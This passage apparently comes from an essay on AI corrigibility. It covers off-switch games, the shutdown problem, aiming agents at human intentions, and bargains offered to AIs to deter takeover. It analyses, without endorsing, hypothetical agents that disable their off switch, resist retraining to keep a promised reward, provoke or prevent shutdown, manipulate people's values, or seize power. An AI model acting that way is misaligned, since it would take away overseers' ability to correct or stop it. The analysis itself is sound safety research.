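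Neth also doubts that AIs will always want to learn. The theorem that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. An agent that gives special weight to the worst outcomes may avoid information because it could be misleading. Correct updating is also so demanding that real machines could at best approximate it. These objections show that nobody can guarantee deference, but they don't show how often it would fail. Neth answers that one failure could be irreversible, for example if an AI went ahead with a plan to stop climate change that permanently turned the sky orange.

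Even a human who never errs may not know enough to correct an agent well. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a human who wants to delete some files with an AI's help. The human knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. Only the AI knows which version the code it has obtained was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

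| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human does best by saying yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, and the average result is 1. If the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is 1.75. The best plan therefore has the AI sometimes act without permission, even though the human and the AI want the same thing and neither makes a mistake.

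Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information, or the AI less, sometimes makes the AI defer less often. The reliable way to make the AI defer is to have it tell the human everything it has observed, because the human can then safely make every decision. That would be easy with the files, since the AI could say which kind of code it had. It would be much harder for an agent that knew far more than anyone could absorb. If that agent also knew everything the human knew, it would have no reason to defer.

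Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede another limit: the robot in their game can learn what the human wants only by waiting for the human's decision. If it had other ways to learn this, it might disable its off switch, find out what the human wants, and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an extreme version, in which an advanced agent believes that its true goal depends on its programmers and takes them apart, molecule by molecule, to discover what the goal is. Such an agent must know very little about people, since almost anyone could tell it that the programmers would object. But an agent could learn the same things harmlessly, by observation, and would then have just as little reason to defer.

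An agent can become certain about what people want and still be wrong, if the truth was never among the possibilities it considered. Some people see no harm in an agent that stops asking once it has really learned what people want, but its certainty doesn't show that it has. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an imaginary AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't quite sure which colour that is. It has a reason to ask about the colour but not about the paperclips, because it has no doubts about them.

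A subtler fault could have the same result. Suppose an agent is unsure which day people would most like to live through, but has never considered that they might not want to repeat it. It would consult them carefully about which day to choose, but if they later begged for a change, it might conclude that they had described the day badly.

### Aiming at what people mean

Designers could try to avoid such gaps by aiming the agent at whatever humans are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they knew more and were wiser, instead of giving it a list of human desires. An agent with this goal wouldn't need to like novelty, because it would provide novelty as soon as it understood that people wanted it.

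In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that this proposal makes the task smaller. Nobody would have to identify every human desire, weight each correctly, and allow for how morality might improve over thousands of years. They think any attempt to do that would be doomed. Under the proposal, the task can't be harder than getting an AI to adopt one goal that refers to humanity and its aims.

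Yudkowsky and Soares expect even that single goal to be hard to get right. The agent would need to understand correctly who counts as "humanity", what those creatures are trying to do, and how to help them do it. Each of these involves value judgements. For instance, a man who lights a cigarette while trying to quit smoking is trying to do two things at once, and an agent trying to help him has to decide which one counts. Yudkowsky and Soares think people could one day learn to build such an agent, but they call it a "pipe dream" for AIs that developers grow by training and don't understand, especially if developers are racing one another.

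In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) doubts that the target is well defined. Someone's intention could be an explicit instruction, a broader aim, an expected consequence, or a result the person would have approved of. Unless people settle beforehand which of these they mean, they can call almost any bad result "unintended". Human values also differ from person to person and change over time.

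An agent that follows what people mean can adapt when their desires change, unlike one that follows a fixed list. But the agent may cause those changes itself. Großmann points out that an AI can influence the values by which people later judge it. Neth similarly worries that Rob might find it easier to make Alice want the hotel than to find a hotel she wants. An agent whose goal is for people to get what they are trying to get could succeed by persuading them to try for less, an incentive that a fixed list of desires doesn't create.

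Großmann is right that nobody can write down one exact target that everyone would accept. This weakens the argument about catastrophe less than it seems to, because people who disagree about much else still agree that they don't want to be killed or made to repeat the same day forever. An agent that got only the points of agreement right would avoid the worst outcomes. The disagreements are a reason to keep people able to object, since no single reading of their intentions will satisfy everyone.

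Großmann thinks that people will have to keep monitoring and adjusting AI indefinitely, rather than certify a system once and leave it alone, because rare failures add up and agents that behave well separately may behave badly as a group. This would be much the same cycle of checking and correcting that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, but for a whole society instead of one robot.

### Is roughly corrigible good enough?

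Christiano is more hopeful that correction can work without a precise target. He argues that a roughly corrigible agent wants people to be able to correct it, so it would help them find and repair its remaining faults. Developers would only need to make the first agent corrigible enough for this process to start. Each version could then help them make the next one a little better.

Suppose an agent reports nine in ten of its own faults and its developers repair them. If each round catches the same proportion, a tenth of the faults remain after one round and a hundredth after two. But the agent may not regard some of its faults as faults. An agent with no liking for novelty might honestly report every bug in its planning and never mention that its plans repeat the same day forever. More honest reports wouldn't reveal this, so people would have to notice it themselves. They would have a good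 chance if the agent described its plans clearly and waited for their reaction.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think willingness to be corrected matters far more than a precise account of what humans mean, but they doubt this willingness would last. An agent that lets people change its goal is letting them direct it toward outcomes it doesn't currently want. They describe this as a kind of injury to the agent's ability to steer, and they expect it to be harder to maintain as the agent becomes more capable.

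In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley describes the difficulty as meeting three requirements at once. The agent should shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. It is easy to meet only some of these. For example, an agent that does nothing never interferes with its button, but it doesn't pursue its goals competently.

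Suppose an agent expects 10 points from finishing its task, and its designers also award it points for being shut down. If shutdown is worth 9, the agent has a reason to prevent it. If shutdown is worth 11, the agent has a reason to get someone to press the shutdown button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. It leaves the decision to people only if shutdown is worth exactly 10, and then it doesn't care whether the button works, so it wouldn't give up even a hundredth of a point to mend a broken wire in the button. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, earlier work on the shutdown problem had achieved at best this kind of indifference. Christiano's agent would have to do better, because it is supposed to mend the wire and explain when to press the button.

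The off-switch game shows that correction and competence don't always conflict. In the example where acting was worth −2 and deferring 6, the robot served its own goal better by deferring. They conflict when the agent thinks it knows better than the people correcting it. A more capable agent will think so more often, and will often be right. In the table of confidence levels, a perfect human's advice improves on the robot's best alternative by 6 points when the robot is 60 percent sure, but by only 0.2 when it is 99 percent sure.

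Uncertainty is therefore a weak basis for corrigibility in very capable agents. They would need some other motive for accepting correction, such as valuing people's right to decide even when people are mistaken. Good civil servants, including extremely competent ones, carry out lawful policies that they think unwise. Carlsmith's hope that AIs will refuse to take power relies on such a motive. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that civil servants are human and that nobody knows how to train lasting restraint of this kind into a machine. The dispute is then mainly about training, and the conflict between corrigibility and competence seems real but not decisive.

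### Giving the agent a good enough outcome

People could also improve an agent's prospects under human rule until it would no longer gain by taking over. Carlsmith suggests that they might set up institutions that credibly promise AIs an acceptable outcome. Sharing power in this way doesn't require correcting the agent's desires. For example, people could give an AI that wanted to repeat one perfect day forever a planet to do it on, as long as nobody else had to live there.

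How much people must offer the AI depends on its chance of taking over and on how easily it is satisfied. Suppose a successful takeover gives it everything it wants and a failed one gives it nothing. The table compares an AI that values every unit of resources equally with one whose satisfaction is the square root of its share of the resources, so a quarter of them gives it half of what it wants.

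| Chance that a takeover would succeed | Share needed if every unit counts equally | Share needed if satisfaction is the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The AI can demand more as it becomes more powerful, so humans would give up the least by making the bargain early. The AI could also become more powerful by spending what it receives on computers or allies. A sensible agreement would give the AI things that it values and can't easily use against anyone.

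The AI would also have to believe the promise. If it had a 50 percent chance of taking over and thought people were only 40 percent likely to keep their word, it would turn down even an offer of everything. It would be hard to convince, because governments change and a promise about the distant future has to bind citizens who haven't been born. An AI that had seen its developers lie to it in hundreds of tests might be especially hard to convince.

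Power-sharing can get in the way of correction too. If people change an agent's goal, the new version may not want the reward they promised to the old one. The old version would foresee this and might resist the change to secure its reward. To remove that reason to resist, people would have to promise to keep providing some of what the agent used to want, even after training it to want something else.
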